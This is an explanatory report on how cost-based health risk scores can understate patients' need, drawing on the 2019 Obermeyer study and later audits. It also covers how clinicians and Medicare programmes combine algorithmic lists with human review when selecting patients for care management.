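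CMS's *ACO REACH Improves Healthcare Quality* (2026) reports better quality and lower gross spending over the programme's first four years. Net savings in 2024, after Medicare's payments to the ACOs, were not statistically significant. The Shared Savings Program still has a related adjustment, based on the share of an ACO's patients who have Medicaid or a low-income drug subsidy. CMS (2025) renamed it from "health equity benchmark adjustment" to "population adjustment".

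### The case for payment that only predicts

A reasonable argument for leaving out all such adjustments is that risk adjustment keeps plans indifferent between members only if payment matches expected cost. Any deliberate departure from expected cost makes some members more profitable and others less so. Plans that are overpaid for a group may recruit more of its members without treating them any better, and the members whose payments are reduced to fund the adjustment become slightly less attractive to plans.

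A purely predictive formula is also easier to check, because analysts can compare its payments with actual costs. Officials must choose a fairness target without such a test, and later officials can change it. In REACH, CMS changed the amounts and the measure after a single year. Those who take this view would rather pay for interpreters, transport or new clinics from a separate budget, where the public can see how much the government spent and what it bought. Shenfeld and colleagues also warn that flat corrections by race rely on unreliable race data and may introduce unintended biases.

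The argument about incentives is good, but it proves less than its supporters want, because Medicare's formula already departs from pure prediction. CMS overrides some of the regression's weights and leaves out past spending because it cares how plans and doctors will respond. If CMS accepts such departures to discourage waste, it can hardly rule them out in principle to make up for missing care. It is harder to determine whether they work, and REACH's first year gives little reason to be confident that modest payments will change who gets care.

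Separate funding seems the safer choice where a government will provide it, since it can go directly to a clinic or a patient. Where a government won't, constrained regression loses little accuracy and benefits more than the groups it targets. Under either policy, a payer could publish its predictive ratios by race, region and disability every year. Readers would have to be careful about interpreting a high ratio as generous payment. The ratio of 1.17 for Hispanic members is high partly because they received less care, which lowered the Medicare spending in the denominator.

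## Why a cost prediction can understate need

A score can correctly predict low spending for an ill person because that person gets little treatment. The prediction does no harm in a budget, but it harms the person when a health system uses the score to decide who gets a nurse, because they are ranked far down the list.

### Equal illness, unequal spending

The mechanism takes one line of arithmetic. Let *need* stand for what a person's care would cost in a year if she got everything her illness called for, and let *access* stand for the share of that care she actually gets:

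*spending = need × access*

Two hypothetical women, Ruth and Joan, have equally severe heart failure and diabetes. Proper care for either would cost $12,000 a year. Ruth lives near her clinic and gets all the care she needs. Joan works shifts, has no car and goes without a quarter of hers, so her insurer spends $9,000. If a model predicts the spending on each woman exactly, and the average member costs $6,000, Ruth's score is 2.0 and Joan's is 1.5. A care management programme that takes everyone at 1.8 or above will take Ruth but not Joan, who is just as ill and has more trouble getting care.

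Joan would have to be sicker than Ruth to qualify. A score of 1.8 corresponds to $10,800 of spending, and dividing spending by access gives need. That need is $10,800 for someone with Ruth's access and $14,400, a third more, for someone with Joan's. Among people with equal scores, those with less access are therefore sicker.

The forecasts in this example are accurate, with a predictive ratio of exactly 1 for both women. A larger dataset or a better algorithm would only make the forecast of Joan's $9,000 more certain. The fault is label bias, meaning that the label (cost) differs from what the user wants to know (need), and differs more for some groups than for others. The difference between groups is essential, because if every member got three quarters of the care she needed, all costs would fall by a quarter and the scores, which are scaled to an average of 1.0, wouldn't change.

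In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) trace the problem to designers using cost as a proxy for need because need is hard to measure and cost is easy. Designers also use need as a proxy for the benefit a patient would get from the programme. A patient's needs reflect her health, but her costs also reflect her access to care.

Poor access to care can lower spending, but it can also raise it when an untreated illness leads to an emergency department visit. Data are needed to establish whether people with less access cost less than equally ill people with better access.

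### The 2019 study

Outsiders can rarely test a commercial risk score because the companies that sell these scores keep the details private. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, however, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one score's inputs, label and predictions, along with the patients' medical records.

The patients came from the primary-care practices of one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. 6,079 identified as Black, and 43,539 identified as white and no other race. All had insurance, 71% of them commercial and 29% Medicare, and their average age was 51. The hospital used a widely sold algorithm that predicted each patient's total spending in the following year from a year of claims data (age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs). The developer had deliberately left race out. Patients above the 97th percentile of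 predicted spending qualified automatically for a care management programme, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply similar tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

Obermeyer and colleagues checked the score's calibration by race. A score without bias, in their definition, satisfies this condition at every value R:

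*average outcome of Black patients with score R = average outcome of white patients with score R*

The algorithm's scores corresponded to similar costs for Black and white patients but to different levels of health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among white patients.

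Laboratory results and vital signs, which don't depend on how readily doctors record diagnoses, show the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, higher cholesterol, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia than white patients. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated from earlier research that a gap of that size implies a 30% difference in death rates, and that the 5.7-point gap in the upper blood pressure reading implies a 7.6% difference.

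A cost prediction can understate Black patients' need because insurers spent $1,801 a year less on them than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Some of that gap could come from a less expensive mix of diseases, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Most of the gap, $1,144, remained.

An analyst who looked only at average spending would have missed that it understated Black patients' need. Black patients cost more on average than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker. But their costs were only 12% higher, while they had 58% more active conditions (1.9 each against 1.2).

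The mix of care also differed. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9) and more emergency visits (0.35 compared with 0.19). Insurers spent less on surgery and specialists for Black patients and more on dialysis. So late care raised some of their costs, but not by enough to offset the savings from care they missed earlier.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so access to care must depend on more than coverage. Obermeyer and colleagues point to transport, inflexible jobs, childcare, mistrust of medicine and doctors' attitudes. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, in which patients with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. They did not measure how much each cause contributed at their own hospital. A health system would need to know this to close the gap in care, but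 the score is too low whatever the cause.

### What the 46.5% figure means

In the study's most quoted result, a simulation that removed the bias raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues kept the size of the programme fixed and compared white patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients below it. They swapped the two whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and continued until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. In a programme with 1,000 places, that would take 288 swaps.

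The simulation gives every active condition equal weight, so an underactive thyroid counts as much as kidney failure. It exchanges patients according to how ill they turned out to be during the year the score was meant to predict, which nobody could know when choosing patients for a programme. It also exchanges patients only across racial lines, so a white patient with six conditions who fell just below the cut-off never displaces a white patient with two. The result measures how much illness the score missed, but it does not forecast whom a better score would select.

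When Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label from cost to illness, the Black share was 26.7%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that this change would have raised the share to 46.5%, mistaking that figure for a forecast of the label change's effect.

### Changing the label

For that experiment they built three new models with the same method and inputs, again without race, and changed only the label. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They trained each model on a random two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest predictions under each label.

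| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

(The starting point here is 14.1%, and not the 17.7% of the simulation, because the total-cost model is the researchers' own and not the commercial algorithm.)

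Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubles the Black share of the selected group, but the group then accounts for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%, a drop of about a quarter. Obermeyer and colleagues call the three models' performance "notably similar", though a finance director might disagree because of that drop.

But total cost is a strange target for a care management programme. According to the evidence the paper cites, such programmes don't reduce spending across the board. They mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. At identifying patients with high avoidable costs, a score trained on chronic conditions does only half a percentage point worse than one trained on total cost. A score trained on avoidable costs does best, and the share of Black patients in its top group is about 50%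 higher than under total cost. So even an insurer whose only aim was to prevent expensive hospital stays would have a reason to stop using total cost as the label.

Health has no single correct measure, so a health system may want to compare several labels. This may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, was enough to identify the least biased of these three labels.

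Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's developer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients from its national data and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had an excess of 48,772 active chronic conditions over white patients. The two teams then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

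That is a large improvement for a change that needed no new statistical technique. But a large improvement should be expected, because the new index partly predicted health and the measure of bias was a count of illnesses. The trial also used stored data. Obermeyer and colleagues described it as a first step and hoped that a later version of the product would include the improvement.

### Why leaving race out did not prevent the bias

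The score was racially biased even though race was not one of its inputs, because the bias was in the label, the outcome the model was trained to predict. The developer had fitted the model to match what insurers spent, and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on others with the same illnesses. Past costs and procedures reflected that difference, so the predictions did too. If Joan cost $9,000 last year, a model can predict roughly $9,000 for this year without knowing her race.

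Adding race would not have fixed the score either. Its predictions already matched the costs of both groups, so race could have improved them very little. Medicare's payment formula overpredicts spending for Black patients by $691 a year. Adding race to such a model would make its cost predictions more accurate by lowering Black patients' scores, which would give them lower priority in a care management programme.

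When the label is sound, including race can make a prediction fairer. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated the risk of diabetes for 18,000 adults in a national survey that included blood tests. In one example, a model that used only age and body mass index put a slim 30-year-old Asian patient's risk at 1.15%, below the 1.5% at which screening is worthwhile. But close to 2% of Asian patients with that predicted risk had diabetes. Adding race and ethnicity to the model removed this error.

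They then trained a model to predict only whether a doctor had ever diagnosed diabetes, where the earlier label had also counted people with a positive blood test. This model also used race and ethnicity, but it underestimated risk for every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. One likely reason is that people who see doctors less often are less likely to get a diagnosis. Information about race could not restore the undiagnosed cases, because the label did not include them.

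*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that label bias is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. The commercial score is a good example. Its developer had excluded race, and its cost predictions were about right for both Black and White patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected automatically, so comparing these shares would have suggested that the programme favoured them. The bias became apparent only when someone compared the score with an outcome other than the cost it was built to predict.

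### When fewer inputs work better

Some health systems have claims data but no better label than cost. They can still choose the inputs, and removing some may help, although the usual advice in machine learning is to include all available information and let the algorithm discard what is useless. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows when that advice fails.

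They compare a simple model, which predicts cost from some inputs X, with a fuller model that also uses extra information Z. The question is which prediction comes closer to true need. With "error" meaning the average squared difference from need, they prove that:

*error of the fuller model − error of the simple model ≥ −2 × average covariance of the fuller model's prediction with need, among people with the same X*

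If that covariance is zero or negative, the right-hand side is zero or positive, so the fuller model cannot do better than the simple one. Extra information does harm when it raises the predictions for people who need no more care, or even less, than others who otherwise look alike in the data.

Ruth and Joan illustrate the case of zero covariance. Let X be their diagnoses and Z be last year's spending. From diagnoses alone, a model predicts their average cost, $10,500, for each woman, which is $1,500 less than the $12,000 of care each needs. With past spending added, it predicts $12,000 for Ruth, which matches her need, and $9,000 for Joan, which is $3,000 too low. The average squared error in predicting need doubles, from 2.25 million to 4.5 million, even though the model now predicts cost perfectly.

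Someone has to judge how the extra input relates to need, which is difficult because nobody has measured need. Past spending is still some indication of illness. Among people with the same diagnosis code, those who cost more last year may well have more severe disease, and in that case removing past spending could lose more than it gains. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also show that if cost differs from need only by random noise, more information generally improves the prediction. Before deciding whether to remove an input, an analyst therefore needs a theory of why some people cost more than others.

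Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared two cost models on a synthetic version of the 2019 data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of real patient records. One model used all 150 predictors, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic facts, including race. The researchers then counted how many of the patients selected by each model had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more such patients, and more Black patients, at every programme size they tried. Both models were trained to predict the same flawed label, cost. Because the researchers removed past costs and demographic facts together, the comparison doesn't show which removal helped more.

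### How far the finding reaches

The study covered only one academic hospital. The best evidence that its finding applies more widely is the developer's replication, particularly since the company had no obvious interest in confirming a fault in its own product. The algorithm was also typical of the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. But every patient at the hospital had insurance and a place in a primary-care practice, so the study provides little evidence about people with neither, whose spending may understate their needs even more.

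The measure of need is more open to doubt. It counts a chronic condition only after someone has diagnosed it, and the diabetes example from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggests that diagnoses miss more illness among minority groups. If that was also true at the hospital, the actual gap was wider than 4.8 conditions against 3.8, and a score retrained on diagnoses would still be too low for people who seldom see a doctor. The count can also rise when a clinic puts more effort into coding, even if its patients are no sicker. The laboratory results avoid that problem, but they exist only for patients who had the tests.

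Some cost models may not have this fault. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) ran a version of the 2019 test on two Medicare models sold by their employer, Milliman. They scored people in traditional Medicare on their 2016 claims and counted their chronic conditions in 2017. Black members were younger on average (66, against 72 for white members), so Rode and Leida drew a white sample with a similar spread of ages, leaving 135,247 people in each group. Among the 3% with the highest scores under Milliman's machine-learning model, white members had an average of 21.7 chronic conditions and Black members had 21.5. In 10,000 random resamples, the difference in this top group never exceeded 5%.

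Rode and Leida suggest that the models' design explains the result. The models leave out past costs and make little use of procedure codes, so low spending in one year doesn't directly pull down the next year's score. They also factor in whether a diagnosis came from an emergency department or hospital stay, which may help identify people who get care late. This explanation fits well with what Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found when they removed past costs.

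The test can't confirm this explanation, however, because Rode and Leida did not run the same models with past costs added. Their figures also allow another. In the age-matched sample, Black and white members had almost the same number of recorded conditions (9.4 and 9.3), and Black members cost about 7% more. At the hospital in the 2019 study, by contrast, Black patients cost $1,801 less than white patients with the same number of conditions. If Milliman's data contain no such shortfall in spending, even a score that used past costs might have passed the test.

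The shortfall may have been absent among these Medicare members, many of whom had qualified through disability, or it may not have shown up in the claims. Rode and Leida derived both the scores and the condition counts from claims, so unrecorded illness is missing from both, as they acknowledge. They had no laboratory results to check against. Another limitation is that a vendor was testing its own product, although the report does include some unflattering results, such as larger errors in the cost predictions for individual Black members. The test is decent evidence that the two models rank recorded illness evenly by race, but it provides no evidence about undiagnosed illness.

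*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond race to examine which patients the commercial score gets wrong. It uses the same synthetic data as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, with 48,784 patient-years. The researchers first converted each risk score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. They then grew a large set of decision trees to predict the same number from patients' earlier records, without using race or sex. They grouped patients who often ended up at the same branch tip into "pockets". They formed the pockets on one part of the data and tested the score on another, so that they would not mistake chance patterns in the first part for findings.

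Across the whole test sample, the converted score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions per person, close to the 1.36 observed. But large errors in opposite directions cancelled out in this average. For a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, about a third of the total, the score was too low by 0.78 conditions per person. It was too high for the four healthier groups. The largest overestimate was for patients without routine laboratory tests but with higher past costs, for whom the score predicted 0.92 conditions and the records showed 0.20. A second way of grouping patients isolated the 3% with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, for whom the score predicted 4.3 conditions and the records showed 7.7.

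A cost score can understate need among the sickest patients of any race. This affects Black patients more often because 49% of their records fell in the high-blood-pressure group, compared with 33% of white patients' records. But that explains only part of the racial gap. Across the whole sample, the score understated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than white patients', and the difference was still 0.61 within that group, where the patients compared had similar medical histories.

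Repairing the score by raising predictions for everyone in that pocket would help the many Black patients there, but it would leave the racial gap within the pocket unchanged. Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions was more effective. When Modenesi and colleagues trained their own model this way, they detected no racial gap within any pocket, although a small gap of 0.13 conditions remained overall. A matching model trained on cost had much larger gaps.

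The cost-trained model also overstated women's illness relative to men's, by 0.73 conditions. This may be because women use more care than equally healthy men. If so, training on cost would also understate the needs of men who avoid the doctor. The gap was much smaller for the commercial score, at 0.11 conditions, so the problem doesn't affect every cost model equally.

These findings don't independently confirm the 2019 study, because the synthetic records imitate those of the same hospital. Modenesi and colleagues say that their findings describe the released data and not the original patients. They also treat recorded conditions as the truth, so their audit can't detect illnesses that doctors missed. A health system could still use the pockets, because it needs only a new patient's earlier records to assign her to one. It could identify people in pockets where its score tends to be too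 low and ask a clinician to review their cases before using the ranking to decide who gets help.

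## What a clinician must add before a patient is selected

A clinician who reviews a risk-score list can remove people who don't need the programme and add people the score ranked too low. Both corrections depend on information the score lacks. Health systems call this process two-step or hybrid selection because an algorithm goes first and a person second, though in practice it takes four steps.

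### From a ranked list to an enrolled patient

| Step | Who does it | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a list from the score | An analyst at the insurer or health system | Claims, age and sex, sometimes hospital alerts |
| Review each name | The patient's doctor, often with a nurse care manager | The score, the diagnoses and service use behind it, the medical record, and what they know of the patient |
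| Add people the score missed | Doctors, nurses, social workers, hospital discharge staff | The patient in front of them, often with no score at all |
| Ask the patient | The nurse or care manager who would work with her | Her own account of what she needs and wants |

*Implementing a Hybrid Approach to Select Patients for Care Management* (2016) describes how Partners HealthCare, a large hospital and clinic network in Massachusetts, carried out the first two steps in 2013. Its algorithm started with 63,629 Medicare patients. It kept those whose Impact Pro score for future spending passed a threshold, then looked for certain combinations of chronic illness and service use, which left 7,651 patients. Practices had reviewed 2,605 of them the year before. Of the other 5,046, a quarter were removed before any doctor saw the list because they had died, moved away, entered long-term care, switched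 to a private plan or had no primary-care doctor at Partners. A clerk can make these checks, which may prevent calls to the families of patients who have died.

The doctors received the remaining names with the conditions, service use and scores that had led to each patient's selection. They had to decide whether each patient was at high risk of a poor outcome and, if so, whether the care management programme would suit the patient.

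A reviewer who works only from the algorithm's list can remove patients but can't add any, so referral needs to be a separate step. *Identifying High-Cost, High-Risk Patients Using Administrative Databases in Tuscany, Italy* reports that an algorithm identified 1,254 patients of 40 family doctors as complex cases. The doctors confirmed 808, rejected 446 and added 302 whom the algorithm had missed, so more than a quarter of the final 1,110 patients came from the doctors alone.

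The patient makes the final decision about whether to join the programme. Whoever calls her should explain what it offers and that she can refuse without losing her ordinary care. Medicare already requires consent for Advanced Primary Care Management, a set of services it pays doctors for monthly. The patient agrees verbally or in writing, and Medicare tells her that she can stop at any time.

### What the reviewer has to supply

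Some of the clearest examples of what claims data miss come from *Socially situated risk*, for which Nong and Adler-Milstein (2021) interviewed 19 administrators at 13 physician organisations in Michigan. These organisations help doctors' practices run insurers' programmes.

The reviewer first adds information about recent changes in the patient's health. One administrator said that when care managers phoned people on a claims-based list, the episode that caused last year's high cost was often over. Someone who had an expensive operation in spring and recovered by autumn can come off the list. A patient who went home from hospital last week with four new prescriptions may belong on it, even though the bills haven't arrived.

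Daily functioning can also change a decision in either direction. Another administrator described phoning a listed patient and reaching him on the golf course, which suggested that he didn't need intensive help. The administrator also mentioned people of nearly 100 who might need services but didn't qualify because they had one chronic condition and took one drug. A reviewer can ask about daily functioning directly. The SCAN Foundation's *Opportunity to Enhance the Use of Health Risk Assessments* (2014) reports the warning signs that one questionnaire company tells insurers to look for, including three or more falls in six months, and difficulty with more than two basic activities, such as washing or dressing, in someone with no paid caregiver.

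A clinician must also add what they know about the patient's caregiver and home. The invented 72-year-old woman kept the same score after losing the husband she relied on. An administrator in Michigan described how a doctor or care manager who knows that a low-scoring patient has lost a spouse overrides the algorithm and marks the patient high-risk. Housing can matter as much. A man with diabetes who loses his flat may have no refrigerator for his insulin, and a social worker who knows this would move him up the list while his claims still look unremarkable.

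Barriers to care are harder to notice because the evidence is usually something that didn't happen. Joan, from the earlier example, fell below the cut-off because she went without some of the care she needed. Her doctor might see two missed appointments and an uncollected prescription, ask why, and learn that she works shifts and has no car. He could then refer her despite her score. *Targeting patients for multimorbid care management interventions* (Shadmi and Freund, 2013) adds that doctors can refer people who haven't been insured long enough to have many claims.

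A patient's goals can justify leaving her off the list even when her risk is very high. At Partners, doctors were less likely to refer high-risk patients who had used hospice care. Someone in hospice has usually chosen comfort over further attempts at cure, and the hospice team already coordinates her care, so adding a nurse with another set of targets may burden her.

Finally, the reviewer has to know what the programme does. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, give the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, whose predicted costs are high but who can't use a care manager until much later in his recovery. A patient at a comprehensive cancer centre may already have a care coordinator, and a second one could confuse her. A person who has just started insulin, or whose insurer is refusing to cover a drug, may cost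 less than either but could use help this week.

Insurers can gather some of this information without a clinician. Carroll, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Risk Stratification Using AI and Social Determinants of Health*, studied a Medicaid programme in the Chicago area that surveyed members about their health and social circumstances. Its model combined the answers with claims, care managers' data and hospital alerts. Among members enrolled for more than a year, it identified 41% of the top 5% of spenders, compared with 29% for a standard model based on claims and demographics. The study can't separate the effect of the new data from that of the newer statistical method, and five of its six authors worked for the organisation that built the model. The model also still predicted cost, so a member like Joan could answer every question and get a low score.

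### How far clinicians and algorithms disagree

Doctors at Partners judged 86.3% of the listed patients to be at high risk and referred 77.2% of those to care management. About two thirds of the listed patients were therefore both judged to be at high risk and referred.

Patients whom doctors judged high-risk tended to be older, with higher risk scores, more hospital stays and more newly diagnosed conditions. Among these patients, risk scores and past hospital use had little to do with whom doctors referred. Doctors were more likely to refer those who were older, lived in poorer areas and had not used hospice care. This difference is some evidence that doctors were using knowledge of their patients' lives and not just the score.

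But the decision also depended heavily on where the patient was registered. After adjustment for differences between patients and between doctors, the share of patients judged high-risk ranged from 36% to 99% across the 35 practices, and the share referred from 18% to 96%. Some of this variation may be reasonable, since a practice with its own addiction counsellor has less need for an outside programme, but it's hard to believe that all of it is. Partners gave the practices reference guides and trained regional medical directors in the review, but left each decision to the practice.

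The study probably also overstates the value of the doctors' review. It left out 788 patients, about a fifth of those on the lists sent to practices, because their doctors had given every patient the same answer. Some of those doctors may have been right, but others may have ticked the same box each time without considering the individual patient.

Doctors who choose patients without seeing the algorithm's list pick mostly different people from the ones it lists. Freund, Gondan and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of physician referral and insurance claims data-based risk prediction*, asked 14 family doctors in south-western Germany to name up to 30 patients each for a planned programme to prevent hospital stays. Commercial software separately selected patients from the same practices whose predicted chance of a hospital stay was in the top tenth. Both methods covered only people with certain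 chronic illnesses, such as diabetes or heart failure. The doctors chose 233 people and the software chose 311, but only 30 were on both lists.

The programme did not start until the end of 2010, so the researchers could see what happened to both groups without it. The table leaves out the 30 people whom both methods chose.

| | Chosen by doctors only | Chosen by software only |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 203 | 281 |
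| In hospital at least once in 2007 | 16% | 70% |
| In 2008 | 22% | 66% |
| In 2009, the year of selection | 27% | 47% |
| In 2010 | 26% | 49% |
| Died in 2010 | 2% | 10% |

The software was clearly better than the doctors at finding people who would go into hospital. But the number of hospital stays among the doctors' patients rose by an average of 34% a year over the four years, while it fell by 15% a year in the software's group. Freund and colleagues suggest that doctors may therefore be able to predict decline in patients who are still fairly well. However, the share of the doctors' patients who went into hospital had already risen by 2009 and then levelled off, so the doctors may instead have noticed a decline that was under way. That would still be useful information for a programme, because the software used data from 2007 and 2008 and couldn't have detected the decline.

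American practices' own risk ratings also differ from the standard score. *Primary care practices' ability to predict future risk of expenditures and hospitalization* (Dorr, Ross and colleagues, 2021) compared six Oregon practices' ratings with HCC scores for 40,342 patients. Most of these practices had started from an algorithm and adjusted it. The researchers made the two top tiers about the same size, and roughly 39% of the people in one were also in the other. (The paper reports 39% as the share of all patients rated high by either method, but its other figures imply that this share was about 24%.) Among the 3,381 patients with reliable outcome records, the practices' top tier included 26% of those who were later hospitalized, compared with 36% for the HCC score.

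These comparisons all predate the newest algorithms. Sheth and colleagues' study, published in April 2026, compared two algorithms' rankings, and the care teams didn't know which one they had received, so the study doesn't show whom the teams would have chosen themselves.

### How a list can lose doctors' support

Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan started an intensive care-management programme in 2014 for members of its Medicare Advantage plans with several chronic illnesses. About 1,500 patients enrolled at first. The insurer used an algorithm to determine who was eligible, and six physician organisations passed the names on to practices. Nong and Adler-Milstein interviewed all six, along with seven organisations that worked with other insurers' programmes.

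The administrators complained more about the age of the data than about the mathematics. Lists based on claims arrived every quarter, and one administrator said this made them "always late" in talking to doctors about whom to enrol. Doctors also saw patients on the list who seemed well, while patients they worried about were ineligible. When one programme began, a doctor couldn't nominate a patient who was missing from the list. Practices had hired staff and changed their routines to take part, and when the list conflicted with what doctors knew about their own patients, they doubted the whole programme. Staff spent time checking and editing the list before anyone called a patient.

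Some organisations added their own scores, built from medical records and hospitals' admission and discharge alerts. Others let a doctor or care manager override the result. The administrators thought both changes helped, but the study didn't test whether the revised lists led to better care, and it interviewed no doctors or patients. One administrator said that doctors' knowledge "just surpasses all of the algorithms", but the German and Oregon results contradict this, at least for predicting hospital stays. A programme that depends on doctors to enrol patients still has to take the doctors' confidence seriously.

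### Medicare's two-step rule

Medicare made two-step selection part of Comprehensive Primary Care Plus (CPC+), a programme that gave primary-care practices extra money to coordinate care. It ran from January 2017 to December 2021 with more than 3,000 practices, according to NAACOS. In its guide for practices, CMS (2017) required all of them to assign a risk level to every patient, regardless of insurer. Practices in Track 2, which had additional duties, had to do this in a fixed order. They first applied diagnoses, claims or another algorithm, and CMS expressly excluded the care team's intuition at this stage. The team then adjusted the levels using what it knew, such as whether a patient lived alone, couldn't drive or had memory trouble.

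The fixed order helps because every patient gets a score before anyone's impressions count, including patients the team hasn't thought about for a year. The guide justified the second step by citing a case study in which algorithms missed up to 20% of the patients who might benefit. But it also suggested that teams begin their review with the two highest risk levels. A busy team that followed this advice and ran out of time would remove some golfers from the list but never reach Joan, whose risk level is lower.

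CPC+ partly made up for this by also offering patients short-term care management after an event such as a hospital stay or a new diagnosis, whatever their risk level. Practices had to contact at least 75% of patients within two business days of discharge from their main local hospitals, and had to follow up emergency visits within a week.

*Independent Evaluation of Comprehensive Primary Care Plus (CPC+)* (O'Malley, Fu and colleagues, 2023) found that the programme reduced emergency visits and hospital stays, but not by enough to produce net savings for Medicare. The evaluation covers the whole package, including the extra payments, so it can't isolate the effect of the care team's adjustments.

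Later programmes gave practices more freedom to choose their method. Primary Care First, which began in 2021, called for "risk-stratified care management", and CMS (2021) described its requirements as less prescriptive than those of CPC+. Primary Care First ended on December 31, 2025, according to CMS's *Primary Care First Model Options*. Under Making Care Primary, launched in July 2024, practices also had to sort patients by risk, and AAFP's *Making Care Primary Profile* referred them to an article on a two-step process.

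The law-firm commentary *CMS Proposes New Reimbursement for Advanced Primary Care Management Services* notes that the current payment for these services drew on lessons from CPC+ and Primary Care First. Its requirements include managing the needs of a practice's whole patient population (Foley & Lardner, 2024). CMS pays at three levels and reserves the lowest for patients with no more than one serious, lasting condition. The two-step review now seems to be recommended rather than required.

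### Whom each method overlooks

Referral has biases of its own, so clinicians' knowledge does not simply fill the gaps in the score. Shadmi and Freund describe a study of a heart-failure programme in which the patients most likely to die within 90 days were less likely to be referred. Doctors also know little about people they rarely see. In earlier German research, doctors tended to choose patients who had already taken part in similar programmes. Those patients may well cooperate, but Shadmi and Freund warn of an "under the lamp-post" bias, named after the joke about a man who looks for his keys where the light is best.

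Official wording can encourage this. CMS's *CPC+ Change Package* (2017) told practices to choose high-risk patients who were "amenable to outreach". Practices can reasonably use that criterion to avoid pestering people who have said no, but it is unfair if a receptionist's note that a patient "never shows up" counts against someone who can't get time off work.

Surveys give everyone the same questions, but people who read poorly or speak another language are less likely to answer them. Even the well-organised programme that Carroll and colleagues studied surveyed only about 85% of its members within 60 days of enrolment. Algorithms have the cost bias already described, and a designer could make matters worse by treating poverty as a sign that a patient won't follow advice.

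Rules about suitability can also exclude people. OSF HealthCare, an American hospital group, uses a risk score to pick candidates for a home-monitoring programme, and staff then screen out people with, for example, a current substance abuse problem. *Increasing access to care through digital health for the Medicaid population* describes this as a check on suitability. The programme may be unable to help these people, but somebody should count how many the rule removes and find out whether anything else is available to them.

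Shadmi and Freund recommend combining the methods, though they concede that no rigorous studies had examined how each affects fairness. Combining them helps when one method finds people another misses. But all three will miss a person who has few claims, has no regular doctor and hasn't opened the questionnaire.

### An equity check at each step

A programme can find out where it loses people by following two groups from need to enrolment. In the invented figures below, each group starts with 1,000 people who need what the programme offers.

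| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In need | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Listed by the score | 500 | 400 |
| Accepted by the reviewer | 350 | 280 |
| Added by referral | 60 | 20 |
| Reached by the care manager | 328 | 180 |
| Agreed to enrol | 246 | 135 |

Group A ends up with almost twice as many people enrolled as group B. Checking only the reviewers' decisions and the patients' responses would miss the cause, because in each group reviewers accepted 70% of the listed patients and 75% of the people whom care managers reached agreed to enrol. But the score listed fewer people from group B, doctors referred fewer, and care managers reached 60% of those selected, compared with 80% in group A. Reaching 80% of those selected from group B would enrol another 45 people without any change to the algorithm. This might take evening calls, an interpreter or a visit. The care teams that Sheth and colleagues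 studied did much of their work in places such as barber shops, food banks and homeless shelters.

The first number is the hardest to get, because most programmes know nothing about need among people below the cut-off. The measure of need must not depend on cost, and preferably not on how often a person sees a doctor. A nurse could phone a random sample of people below the cut-off and ask about symptoms, daily functioning and missed care. Suppose group B has 10,000 members below the cut-off, and the nurse finds that 18 of 300 people, or 6%, are in need. This suggests that the score missed about 600 people in the group. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be between 330 and 870, so a programme that wants to compare groups closely will need more calls.

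Sheth and colleagues found consistent effects across sex and across race and ethnicity. But they studied only the 9,266 of 27,531 patients with the highest predicted risk, so their check can't show whether the cut-off excluded one group more than another. Care teams completed at least one meeting or call with 2,845 of the 9,266, or 31%. This measure of engagement doesn't distinguish patients whom nobody reached from those who declined.

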